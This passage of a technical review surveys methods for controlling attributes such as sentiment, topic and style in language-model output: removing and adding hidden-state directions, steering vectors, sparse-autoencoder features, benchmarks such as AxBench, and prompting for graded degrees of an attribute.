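The first column shows how often a word's value along the direction in GPT-2 matched GPT-4's sentiment label, counting only words with extreme values. The second shows how often swapping the value between positive and negative movie-review phrases flipped Pythia's prediction of the phrase's sentiment. A random direction flipped 0.6% of predictions. The probe matched GPT-4's labels most often but flipped less than a third as many predictions as the direction trained for its effect. The comparison is loose because the two columns come from different models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the method behind the last row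 may overfit or push hidden states outside their normal range. Still, that direction was learned from simple template sentences and also worked best on real reviews.

Other attributes may have the same problem. For birth years, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probe directions with directions trained for their effect on the model, and argues that some probes favor features that don't have the intended effect when changed. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that moving hidden states along an accurate emotion probe's direction may not change the emotion of the text.

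### What happens when the direction is gone

Tigges and colleagues also tested how well a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified movie reviews after they removed the sentiment direction. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly beforehand, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction from every token at every layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

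Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the total loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model seems to use it to store a summary of the preceding phrase. Replacing the whole hidden state at each comma with the average hidden state for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction. This suggests that the direction holds most of the information the model uses from commas in this task.

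Names can serve a similar purpose. One set of stories began with sentences like "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", then introduced someone who loves parties and an invitation to a gala. The model had to choose between "excited" and "nervous" to complete "John feels very". Tigges and colleagues traced the information through the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Some heads moved information from the comma after "parties" to the second "John" and to "feels", and later heads used it at those positions to predict the next word. In the simpler movie sentences, the word "movie" had the same role as the second "John".

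The summaries at the commas mattered about as much as the phrases before them. When the researchers swapped in information from a story with the opposite preference, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 37% if they changed only the commas and by 38% if they changed only the phrases. When they put 22 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the preference and the question, the periods that ended the preference sentences mattered 15% more than the words before them. Changing only the hidden states of emotional words may therefore miss much of the sentiment.

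The 76% figure depends partly on a lenient comparison with random directions. A typical random direction carries very little of a hidden state, so removing it changes almost nothing. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They derived directions for eight emotions from labelled Reddit comments and tested them on two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Probes that used only these directions judged the sentiment of tweets with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy.

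Removing the emotion directions lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 for random directions, but it also changed the hidden states much more. When Khan and colleagues scaled down the removal so that it changed the hidden states only as much as removing random directions did, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the random removal. On movie reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, too small to rule out chance after correcting for the number of tests.

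The matched comparison may be too strict. The reported sizes imply that it removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The rest still pointed the same way, so a model that relied on it could often still tell positive from negative. The models' reliance on these particular directions probably lies between what the full and matched removals suggest. Tigges and colleagues found a 38-point loss, which is too large to dismiss, but they didn't compare it with a control that changed the hidden states by the same amount, which would have made the result more convincing.

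Positive and negative sentiment may also have their strongest effects at different layers of a model. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) patched hidden states from sentences about being accepted into or rejected from a PhD program into a neutral sentence about the same program. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the effect of bad news peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the layers, and that of good news at 53% to 66%. This result depends on the definition of the peak, which Venkatesh describes as the layer with the maximum change in a score that rises with positive words. Bad news should lower that score, so if the calculation keeps the sign of the change, the peak for bad news would be the layer where it had the least effect.

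### Tone and audience

A direction learned from movie reviews might reflect how people write movie reviews as well as sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this with texts that describe the same event in different ways. GPT-4o wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. It wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts.

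Du and colleagues ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each event and style, they subtracted the hidden state of the negative text from that of the positive one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction. They then averaged the differences for 33 other events, once over the four tones and once over the four audiences. These averages had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction, depending on the model and how the researchers summarized each text.

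The direction is therefore stable across events, and tone and audience give nearly the same average. But these figures combine all four tones, or all four audiences, so they don't show how closely the direction for formal text matches the one for casual text.

For a single pair of texts, the shared direction accounts for much less. It holds only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between the positive and negative text. Du and colleagues also report that 0.83 to 0.91 of the length remains after they remove the direction. The two results agree because the removed part and the remaining part are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add up:

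remaining length = √(1 − share of squared length)

If the difference between two texts has length 10 and the shared direction accounts for 19% of its squared length, the part along that direction has length √19, or about 4.4, and the rest has length √81, or 9. Removing the direction therefore shortens the difference by only 10%.

Averaging explains how the cosine can be high when the share is low. The part of length 4.4 points the same way in every pair, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If the remaining parts pointed in unrelated directions, averaging 33 pairs would shrink their length from 9 to about 1.6. The average would then have a cosine of about 0.94 with the shared direction, close to the reported values. A direction can therefore closely match the average difference between positive and negative text while leaving out most of the difference between the two texts in a pair.

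Some of what the shared direction leaves out reflects tone and audience. After removing that direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone or audience of a pair more often than with shuffled labels. They don't show that style makes up most of the remainder, which also includes differences in wording and in what happened at each event.

They then tested whether they could change tone without changing sentiment. For each tone, they computed a direction from the training texts and removed any part that lay along the sentiment direction. They prompted Llama to describe an event in one tone and added the direction for another tone to its hidden states. They compared the result with unsteered text and with text steered in a random direction, toward a wrong tone or toward the opposite tone. GPT-4o judged the texts without labels and picked the one steered toward the target tone in 564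 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). Claude Sonnet 5 picked it in 93.6%.

Changing between formal and casual worked almost every time, but changing from restrained to enthusiastic won only 128 of 160 comparisons, with 29 ties. The sentiment stayed as requested in 150 of 152 texts. Because the prompt always stated the good or bad outcome, this result shows that the tone change rarely overrode an explicit request, but it doesn't show whether sentiment would stay fixed without one. The intervention was also strong, with an added vector about 78% as long as the hidden state. Du and colleagues tried this only on Llama and didn't test how well the shared sentiment direction controls sentiment.

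### Topic

There is less evidence of this kind for topic. Several studies show that probes can read topics from hidden states, but they don't show that the models use this information. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on artificial documents that mixed words from five topics. A probe identified a document's main topic 83% of the time when one topic tended to dominate and 71% when the topics were more evenly mixed. Zhang and colleagues also found that hidden states of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT contain information about the topics of ordinary text. In *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023), a probe on a recurrent network explained 62% of the variation in the topic proportions that another model assigned to news articles.

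Other studies changed a model's internal representation of a topic. *Codebook Features* (2023) reports that activating certain internal codes made a model bring the matching topic into its stories. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) built a direction for each topic in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They added up features that another program had found in the hidden states, giving more weight to those most typical of the topic. They then replaced each hidden state's value along that direction with a chosen number, as in the second test above.

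In one example, Gemma continued the words "A text about" while a direction for sports was applied at different strengths. It wrote about local history at strength 10, a coronavirus rumor at 20, and basketball at 30, 40 and 50. The direction influences the topic, but only above a certain strength.

Sentiment runs from positive to negative, so it is natural to look for a single direction and test it by swapping positive and negative values. A topic such as sports has no opposite, and a model needs to distinguish it from many other topics, so Zheng and colleagues used 50 or 100 directions for each collection of texts. To test removal, they set a topic's value to zero and compared the probabilities of documents on that topic with those of other documents. This test measures how the model predicts text rather than how well it recognizes a topic, so its results can't be compared directly with the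 76% loss that Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment.

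## Adding a steering vector to the hidden states

Adding a steering vector during generation leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires no classifier.

### Building the vector

The usual method starts with n pairs of texts that differ in the attribute, such as "The stout was lovely" and "The stout was dreadful". A researcher runs them through the model, records the hidden states h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, and averages the differences:

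v = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

During generation, the program replaces a hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the text the other way. The vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, so a state that is already positive becomes more positive.

Suppose hidden states have two entries. The positive texts give (4, 1) and (2, 4), and the paired negative texts give (1, 2) and (1, 1). The differences are (3, −1) and (1, 3), so their average, v, is (2, 1). The average negative state is (1, 1.5). A strength of 1 moves it to (3, 2.5), which is the average positive state. A strength of 3 moves it to (7, 4.5), far from all four examples. The later layers may never have processed such a state in training, which would explain why strong steering ruins the text.

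*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes the work that introduced the term "steering vector". That work used a small version of GPT-2 and searched for a vector that would make the model produce a given sentence. Subtracting the average vector for negative Yelp reviews from the average for positive ones gave a vector for positive sentiment. The newer method doesn't need a search and takes only one pass through the model for each text.

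### Layer, position, pairs and strength

The best layer seems to depend more on the model than on the attribute. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer of two chat models. The best layer for each model was nearly the same across many datasets, so they chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and layer 21 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5.

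Token position matters both when recording hidden states and when changing them. Tan and colleagues recorded the state at a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) averaged the states over all the tokens of a response, which suits attributes spread throughout a text. A program can add the vector at every token or only at some.

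Pairing the texts is meant to keep everything except the attribute the same. Subbiah and colleagues had the model answer the same questions with and without a given style, and kept only the answers that a judge model confirmed. For a given set of texts, pairing doesn't change the vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

The method doesn't need many pairs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that vectors built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors built from 500 pairs for most of 36 datasets. Braun also varied the prompts used to build the vectors, for example by adding instructions or worked examples. These vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so an attribute doesn't have a single correct steering vector.

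The steering strength has to be tuned for each vector. Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength that expressed a style most clearly while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or more out of 100. A strength value from one study is of little use in another, because its effect depends on the vector's length and the number of layers it is added to.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and steering toward it

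*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning. It used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of features found in Gemma 2's hidden states and cover text, computer code and mathematics. The paper uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a concept.

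For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses served as negative examples. The detection test measured how well a method could recognize the concept in new texts. Some of these texts were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in another sense, such as "stout" to describe a sturdy table. The score is the AUC, the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

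In the steering test, Gemma had to follow ten ordinary instructions per concept while working the concept into its responses. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Parts scored 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero for any part makes the overall score zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question. For each steering vector and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five instructions, and reported the score on the other five. To test prompting, they had a language model write a prompt asking for the concept and put that prompt before the instruction.

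These are the averages over both models and all layers, except that full fine-tuning was tested only on the smaller model:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning of hidden states (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning with few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
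| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Same, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered far better than the other methods, and its lead was wider on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with the difference of averages scored between 0.16 and 0.32 on both.

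The table also shows that a direction can detect a concept well without controlling it well. The difference of averages and the probe detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference of averages scored more than twice as high at steering. Selecting sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Tigges and colleagues found a similar mismatch for sentiment.

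One possible reason is that a classifier gives more weight to entries that vary little within each group, even if they account for a small part of the difference between groups. Suppose positive and negative states differ on average by (2, 1), and within each group the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the entries are uncorrelated, linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, divides each average difference by that entry's variance, which gives the direction (0.5, 4). This direction separates the groups well, but adding it mainly changes the second entry, whereas the groups differ more in the first.

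Training a direction for both detection and steering raised the score considerably, to 0.543. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced a trained method that imitates the changes a prompt makes to hidden states. This method scored higher than prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models, though its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller one. AxBench therefore establishes prompting's lead only over the steering methods of early 2025, though simple averaging still scores far below prompting.

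The benchmark's concepts are unusual, which limits what it can show about attributes such as sentiment. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that they are often too fine-grained and points out that the instructions weren't designed to test particular concepts. Wu and colleagues themselves note that the list is skewed toward individual words. Mentioning a bridge in an unrelated answer is different from making a review more favorable. Researchers still use the benchmark's concepts and models, for example in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026).

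### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a hidden state as a combination of features. Its encoder turns the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a vector for each feature, multiplies it by the feature's number, and adds up the results to approximate the original hidden state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes nonzero numbers, but doesn't specify what any feature should mean. After training, a language model usually labels each feature by examining texts in which it is active.

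To steer with a feature, a program can add its decoder vector d like any other steering vector. Alternatively, it can fix the feature's number at a chosen value c. If the current number is z, this amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z) d

so the strength adjusts to how active the feature already is.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated these features, largely because the labels were poor. They took labels from the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag but rarely in others. They then removed rare tags, as well as features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

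They steered two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by holding the feature at a fixed value, which they chose separately for each feature using 20 responses per candidate value. They present this separate tuning as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that AxBench also chose the strength separately for each concept. The improvement more likely comes from the new labels and the selection of features.

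On several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, although according to the paper's subtitle, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the original descriptions. The experiment shows that some features steer well, but because it used the best matches, it gives little evidence of whether a good feature exists for an attribute a user has in mind.

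Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen mainly because they responded to the right posts could also steer toward the topic. This is more encouraging than AxBench's result for features chosen by detection. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and recommend it more for research than for everyday use.

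### What human readers notice

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge steered texts. They built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments. Each vector is the average hidden state for one emotion minus the average for the other categories. They added the vector at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

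The model responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to compare coffee and tea, with six emotions at eight strengths. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt, 190 in total, all native English speakers who had passed a test of recognizing emotions in text. They rated the intensity of all six emotions and the comprehensibility of each text from 0 to 7. The table gives the average intensity of the requested emotion, followed by comprehensibility:

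| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 / 5.90 | 0.78 / 5.86 | 1.35 / 5.78 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 / 5.79 | 1.32 / 5.87 | 2.29 / 5.84 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 / 5.58 | 3.21 / 4.97 | 2.53 / 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 / 5.00 | 4.60 / 3.47 | 4.50 / 4.90 |
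| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

The joy rating rose from 2.57 without steering to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83. The sadness rating rose from 1.35 to 3.68 at 0.30. Both kinds of text became only slightly harder to understand at the highest strengths. The surprise vector failed, and the surprise rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18 over the full range of strengths.

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15 because the texts remain clear at that level. However, the five emotions that responded to steering then rise by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. A strength of 0.25 is a better compromise for fear, which rises by more than three points while comprehensibility falls by about half a point. For disgust, the same strength reduces comprehensibility by twice as much.

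The vectors also added emotions other than the intended one. Readers gave texts steered toward anger at a strength of 0.25 a score of 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust. An automatic classifier missed some of what readers noticed, because it mostly detected an increase only in the intended emotion. For anger, it often detected disgust instead.

Steering toward an emotion can also change what the text is about. Asked to describe a family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon, spaghetti and board games. With the anger vector added, it wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones. The vector clearly changed more than style, which Diallo and colleagues define as how something is said, with the facts unchanged. The vectors came from unrelated comments instead of matched pairs, so they may include differences in what angry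 and cheerful people write about.

### Styles that are easy or hard to steer

Subbiah and colleagues tested steering vectors for 36 writing styles on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals were among the ten most effective on both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format, a question-and-answer structure, conditional expressions and the third person were among the ten least effective. Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often failed to show the style.

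A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction, which suits a formal tone better than rhyme. For rhyme, the push would need to depend on how the previous line ended and have the most effect at the end of the current one. Subbiah and colleagues add that the styles that are easiest to steer toward are ones language models already use often.

Many vectors tuned on short questions worked less well for emails and especially for summaries, although tweet style became much stronger. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, because the two settings used different judge models and rating scales. Combining up to four vectors also weakened the individual styles with all four combination methods the researchers tried.

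### Why steering can backfire

A vector can work on average and still push some texts the wrong way. Tan and colleagues examined this with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and opinions. One answer to each question expresses the trait, and the other doesn't. They measured the model's preference for the first as

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A slope of 1 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the trait's answer by *e*, or about 2.7.

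If three questions have slopes of 2, 1 and −1.5, the average is 0.5, so the vector seems to work even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on one of the three. In many of the datasets with low typical steerability, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

One cause of the variation was the form of the answers. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether the answer showing the trait was labeled A or B, so the vector shouldn't have favored either letter. Yet steering worked better in some datasets when that answer was A, and in others when it was B. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These factors explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

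An attribute can be mixed up with something else in the same way in ordinary reviews, even though they have no answer letters. Suppose most of the favorable reviews used to build a sentiment vector praise thick, heavy beers. The vector will then partly represent thickness. Adding it might make a stout review more favorable, but it could introduce "heavy" as a complaint in a lager review.

Tan and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent the attribute as a direction at all, or may represent what people call one attribute as several. The two models were easy or hard to steer on similar datasets, which suggests that the problem lies more in the attribute and its examples than in a particular model.

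The vectors usually still worked, but less well, when the researchers changed the instructions around the question. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is a drawback for control, since people often want to steer a model toward something it wouldn't otherwise do.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun found two signs in the training pairs that steering may be unreliable. The first is that the pairs' differences point in different directions. In the two-dimensional example, the differences (3, −1) and (1, 3) are at right angles, so each has a cosine of only 0.71 with their average, the steering vector. Across Braun's 36 datasets, those with higher average cosines tended to show stronger steering and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

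The other warning sign is overlap between positive and negative states along the steering vector. Braun measured their separation as

d′ = |difference of the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and many negative texts lie on the positive side. Steering was also more reliable when d′ was larger.

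*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this from one model to six, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. Agreement between pairs predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

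To see why these measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial hidden states, each combining a known direction with a few unrelated ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the known direction. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of unrelated directions and not at all to how much they overlapped. A low ratio therefore probably means averaging hasn't isolated the attribute.

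These results are compatible with AxBench, where good detectors often steered badly, because the comparisons are different. Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai, use one method for many attributes, while AxBench compares several directions for the same concepts. When the method stays the same, attributes with well-separated examples are easier to steer, but the direction that separates the examples best may not steer best.

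The measures take little compute, because a researcher can calculate them from the training pairs before generating any text. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions and found only correlations. Neither tested whether a high score also predicts fluent text.

### Is the effect really due to the attribute?

The effect of adding a direction, like that of removing one, needs to be compared with the effect of other directions. Researchers often use random vectors of the same length for this. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that this comparison is too easy to pass. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

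Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They compared the real vector with three groups of 320 others:

- random directions
- random combinations of the eight directions along which the hidden states varied most
- vectors built from the same pairs after randomly swapping which text counted as positive

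The main experiment tested whether Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, would stand by a fact when a user got it wrong, but the controls apply equally to style or sentiment. The real vector raised the preference for the right answer by 4.23. Random directions unrelated to the behavior raised it by 1.12 on average, over a quarter as much. No vector in the first two control groups raised it as much as the real vector did, but four vectors with swapped labels raised it more, enough for the real vector to fail the strict statistical test.

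Swapping labels doesn't necessarily remove the attribute from the vector. In the two-dimensional example, reversing neither difference gives the real vector, (2, 1), and reversing both gives its opposite, (−2, −1). Each of these results comes from a quarter of the possible swaps. Reversing just one difference gives (1, −2) or (−1, 2), at right angles to the real vector. In the experiment, the four vectors that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Failing this comparison is therefore weak evidence that the vector is unrelated to its label.

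Reversing the real vector changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90, so the direction clearly mattered. But it wasn't unique, since vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect. The average also hid failures on at least 7 of the 128 questions, where the vector lowered the preference for the right answer by 1.5 or more.

In a further test, Luo and colleagues paired each question in which the user was wrong with one in which the user was right, using two models and two ways of scoring. In three of the four combinations, the vector helped when the user was wrong but did harm when the user was right. The model seemed to be disagreeing with the user more than correcting mistakes. A sentiment vector needs a similar check, because one that makes complaints more favorable might simply make all texts more polite.

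The full set of comparisons is difficult but possible to pass. A vector for continuing English text in French passed on both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while one for reducing toxicity passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. All three passes assume that either text in a pair was equally likely to count as positive under random swapping, and a slight departure from this assumption would overturn them.

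## Asking for an attribute in the prompt, by degree and in combination

Asking for an attribute in the prompt requires no labelled data, classifier or access to the model's hidden states, and in AxBench it worked better than adding a steering vector. Prompting is less reliable when the user wants a specific degree of an attribute or several attributes together.

### A request in place of a label

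Instruction tuning trains a model with the same kind of loss as *CTRL*, but with a written request in place of the control code and a suitable response as the text to predict. The result is still a conditional language model. Unlike control codes, which a model can't interpret unless they appeared in training, requests can combine familiar words in new ways. A model that has learned to respond to "Write a cheerful poem" and "Write a review of this phone" can usually handle "Write a cheerful review of this stout", even if it never saw that request in training.

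A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, while a few-shot prompt also includes worked examples, such as two beers, each with a cheerful review.

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts with guided decoding on Mistral, Falcon and MPT models with 7 billion parameters. Paid raters scored how well each text showed the attribute, from 1 to 10. For positive sentiment, the instruction-tuned Mistral averaged 8.11 with a zero-shot prompt, 7.69 with a few-shot prompt and 7.49 with FUDGE, a guided decoding method. For world news as a topic, the scores were 7.89, 7.72 and 7.14. The paper's first author also did both tasks by hand and scored 8.04 for sentiment and 7.84 for topic.

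The differences are modest. The original Mistral model scored 7.26 for positive sentiment with no control, and each average comes from at most 50 texts. Still, the zero-shot prompt beat every guided-decoding method on all five attributes compared, although Ashok and Póczos did not try to improve its wording. Prompting did worse on irony, where the human author was clearly ahead, and on exact counts. When asked for exactly ten words, Mistral produced ten 14% of the time.

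Those models date from 2023. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and several Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models on a benchmark scored by classifiers. From a prompt alone, the models produced the requested sentiment 86% to 92% of the time and the requested topic 85% to 94% of the time. Results like these help explain why prompting, which also works through any chat interface, is now the usual method.

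### The trouble with "slightly"

A model can satisfy a request for a negative review with anything from mild disappointment to fury. A request for a slightly negative review is harder to satisfy, because the result may be neutral or too harsh. There is also no agreement on how negative "slightly negative" is. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) gives this ambiguity as a reason to set the strength of an attribute with a number instead of words.

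The degree of an attribute is also harder to check. A classifier's probability reflects its confidence in the label, not the strength of the sentiment. "The head fades a little too quickly" is a mild complaint, but a good classifier could assign a 99% probability to the negative label. Checking the degree requires a scorer that measures intensity, and people often disagree about intensity.

In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for stories with positive, negative and neutral endings, with and without "very" in the request. They scored the endings with VADER, a rule-based program that rates sentiment from −1 to 1. Adding "very" made little difference to the scores, which rarely came near either extreme and leaned positive even when the request was for a negative ending.

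A numbered scale seems to work better. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked for five levels of an attribute, from none to the maximum. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 11 to 14 billion parameters on 75 prompts for each of three writing tasks. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts for each prompt in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the resulting order and the requested one, where 1 is a perfect match. For humor, the correlation averaged 0.90 to 0.95 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama.

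Clarity was much harder to control. In written arguments, the correlations were 0.65 for Qwen, 0.52 for Gemma and −0.02 for Llama. At the lowest level, the model had to write an argument with no clarity at all, which may be hard both to write and to judge.

The good results for humor are compatible with the poor ones for "very", because a rank correlation ignores the distances between levels. Five texts with humor scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 are in perfect order, but a reader might not notice any difference between them.

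### Training a model on degrees

Masoudian and colleagues built a model, also called SENSESHIFT, that rewrites one sentence of a text to match a sentiment score given as a label. To prepare the training data, they scored every sentence with VADER, rounded the score to the nearest 0.1, and put a token for that value in front of the sentence. They then trained ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 or 395 million parameters, to fill in missing words, hiding 40% of the words but never the sentiment tokens.

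A user rewrites a sentence by changing its token, say from 0.6 to −0.3. The program then blanks out the whole sentence and fills it in one token at a time. The encoder can use the sentences on both sides of the gap, unlike a model that only reads from left to right.

The tests used 2,000 short stories and 2,000 Yelp reviews, with a random sentence and a random target score in each. The error is the average distance between the requested score and the one that VADER gave the new sentence:

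| Method | Stories: error | Stories: correlation | Reviews: error | Reviews: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Prompt, GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Prompt, OSS-120B | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B trained with the same tokens | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SENSESHIFT, 395 million parameters | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

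With an error of 0.20, a request for −0.3 might typically produce −0.5 or −0.1, so even the best method in the table has trouble separating "slightly negative" from "neutral".

Comparing errors favors the trained models, because VADER both labeled their training data and scored their output. The prompted models were told only that the scale ran from −1 to 1. Correlation is a fairer measure because it doesn't change when a model's whole scale is stretched or shifted. By that measure, the prompted OSS-120B matches SENSESHIFT on stories and slightly beats it on reviews. SENSESHIFT's smaller errors may mostly reflect a closer fit to VADER's scale, although its performance is still impressive with about 1/300 as many parameters.

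The SENSESHIFT model trained on stories did better on reviews than the one trained on reviews, with an error of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.85. The story-trained model had nearly 18 times as many training texts, which may be the reason.

Eight people also compared the story-trained SENSESHIFT with the Gemma model trained on the same tokens. They thought SENSESHIFT matched the requested sentiment better in 31% of cases and Gemma in 28%, and had no preference in the rest. The study didn't include the prompted models.

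In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained a model to follow up to 40 numerical targets at once. The targets are for attributes that a program can calculate, such as the number of words, the number of sentences, and how late in childhood people tend to learn the words. A small network turns the target values into a vector and adds it to the vector for the token that starts the text. During training, Elgaar and Amiri hid a random selection of the targets, usually less than 30%, so that users could later specify as many or as few as they liked.

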